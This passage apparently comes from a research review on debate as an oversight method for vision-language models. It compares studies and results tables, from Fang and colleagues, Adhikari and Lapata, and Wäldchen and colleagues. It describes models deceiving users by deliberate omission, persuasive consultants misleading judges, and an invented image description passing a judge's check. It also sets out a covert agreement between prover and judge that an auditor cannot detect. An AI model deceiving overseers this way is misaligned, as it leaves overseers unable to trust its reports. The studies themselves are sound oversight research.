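The comparison probably does not apply directly to the panel. Four random cells of a digit usually favour the right digit, because the evidence is spread across the image. The evidence against pump A's reading is all in one tag, so averaging over random regions would mostly favour the wrong answer. An opponent who can point to the tag should help most in a case like this, but the comparison did not include one.

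Each player in a four-turn debate also considered only six candidate cells per turn, a limit set to keep computation equal when training judges. This may be why four-turn debates did worse than two-turn ones. The players could not explain their evidence in words. The researchers tried attaching a one-bit signal to each cell, but the players mostly used it to repeat the claim, and accuracy barely changed.

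Results with language models are more favourable to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had models argue about long passages of text. Training debaters to win made judges more accurate, but training consultants to persuade did not.

### Debaters who show regions of a photograph

*Debate with Images* (Fang, Hou and colleagues, ICML 2026) comes closer to the panel. Fang, Hou and colleagues collected 1,013 cases in which a vision-language model might mislead a user about an image, and had people label each response as deceptive or not. One of their six categories is deliberate omission. In one example, a user asks for text to promote a beach, and the model praises the scenery without mentioning the pollution visible in the photograph.

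Two models debate whether a response is deceptive. They can zoom in, draw boxes, sketch on the image or estimate depth. Each operation carries a small penalty, which discourages them from showing the judge too many crops. In one case, a debater uses depth estimates to argue that a wide-angle lens makes a kitchen look larger than it is.

The judge receives the original image along with the debate, so it represents an overseer who can look anywhere in the image but may miss what matters. The table shows how three models performed as judges without a debate.

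| Judge working alone | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 0.30 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human labels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-4o caught only half of the deceptive responses. With the debate, its accuracy rose by a factor of 1.25 and its kappa by a factor of 1.5. This implies an accuracy of roughly 77% and a kappa of roughly 0.45, level with the two stronger models working alone. Independent raters matched the original labels only 85% of the time, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic target.

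This result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of showing regions. The comparison is between one judge alone and a full debate with visual evidence, so some of the gain may come from having two models argue. The result is also weak evidence about an overseer who has only the crops, because a judge with the photograph can still see the pollution if neither debater zooms in on it.

Fang and colleagues argue that a deceptive debater needs more visual evidence than an honest one. This is plausible once an opponent has responded. Before that, leaving something out takes very little evidence, because a model can hide the tag by showing only one crop of the dial.

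### A judge with no image at all

Adhikari and Lapata's experiment is at the other extreme, because the judge saw only text. They used four open vision-language models of about seven billion parameters each and selected questions about perception, college subjects and mathematics on which two of the models disagreed. Each model defended its own answer over two rounds, rather than an assigned one. The judge, a larger language model, read each side's arguments and description of the image.

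In the consultancy version, the judge questioned a single model for the same number of rounds. The table gives accuracy on the disputed questions.

| Model | Alone | As consultant | In debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate did better than consulting a single model in every row, but its advantage shrank from 12.8 points with the weakest model to 0.6 with the strongest. Much of the difference is probably because a debate involving Molmo-O always included a second, usually better model, whereas a judge consulting Molmo-O had only that model's input. These figures suggest that a developer who already knows which model is best can do nearly as well by consulting it alone as by holding a debate.

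In practice the developer may not know. All the consultants except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge considerably more often than they were right, while in debates the models' success roughly matched their accuracy.

The judge saw no part of any image, so this experiment doesn't show whether crops would have helped. The judge checked whether each side's arguments agreed with that side's own description, and a false but consistent account would pass this check. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with an invented description could mislead the judge, and suggest partial visual access as future work.

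Debates held only when two models disagree can miss omissions. If both models overlook the tag and agree that pump A's pressure is too high, no debate takes place. To catch such cases, a developer would have to assign one model to look for objections even when it agrees with the answer.

### A right verdict from uninformative crops

The guarantee that Wäldchen and colleagues prove for Merlin's pieces does not extend to debate, where Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's pieces together.

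A version of their counterexample works with two gauges whose readings always differ by exactly one. The question is which pump has the higher pressure. A crop showing that pump A reads 3 is no help, since pump B could equally well read 2 or 4. Merlin and Arthur can nevertheless agree that Merlin will always show the lower reading. In a debate, Arthur sees Merlin's crop together with one from Morgana, who wants him to be wrong:

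- If Morgana shows the other gauge, Arthur has both readings and can compare them.
- If she shows the same gauge or nothing, Arthur assumes that it is the lower one and answers that the other pump's pressure is higher.

Arthur is right every time, although an outsider could learn nothing from either crop alone. When he has to judge each crop separately, the agreement no longer works, because Morgana can show him the higher reading and he will mistake it for the lower one.

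The counterexample shows that a judge can reach correct verdicts in debates even when the crops don't justify them. An auditor who found only Merlin's crop in the log and didn't know about the agreement could not tell which pump had the higher pressure. Wäldchen and colleagues say that a similar guarantee for debate would require stronger restrictions, either on how Arthur may decide or on the kinds of images involved.
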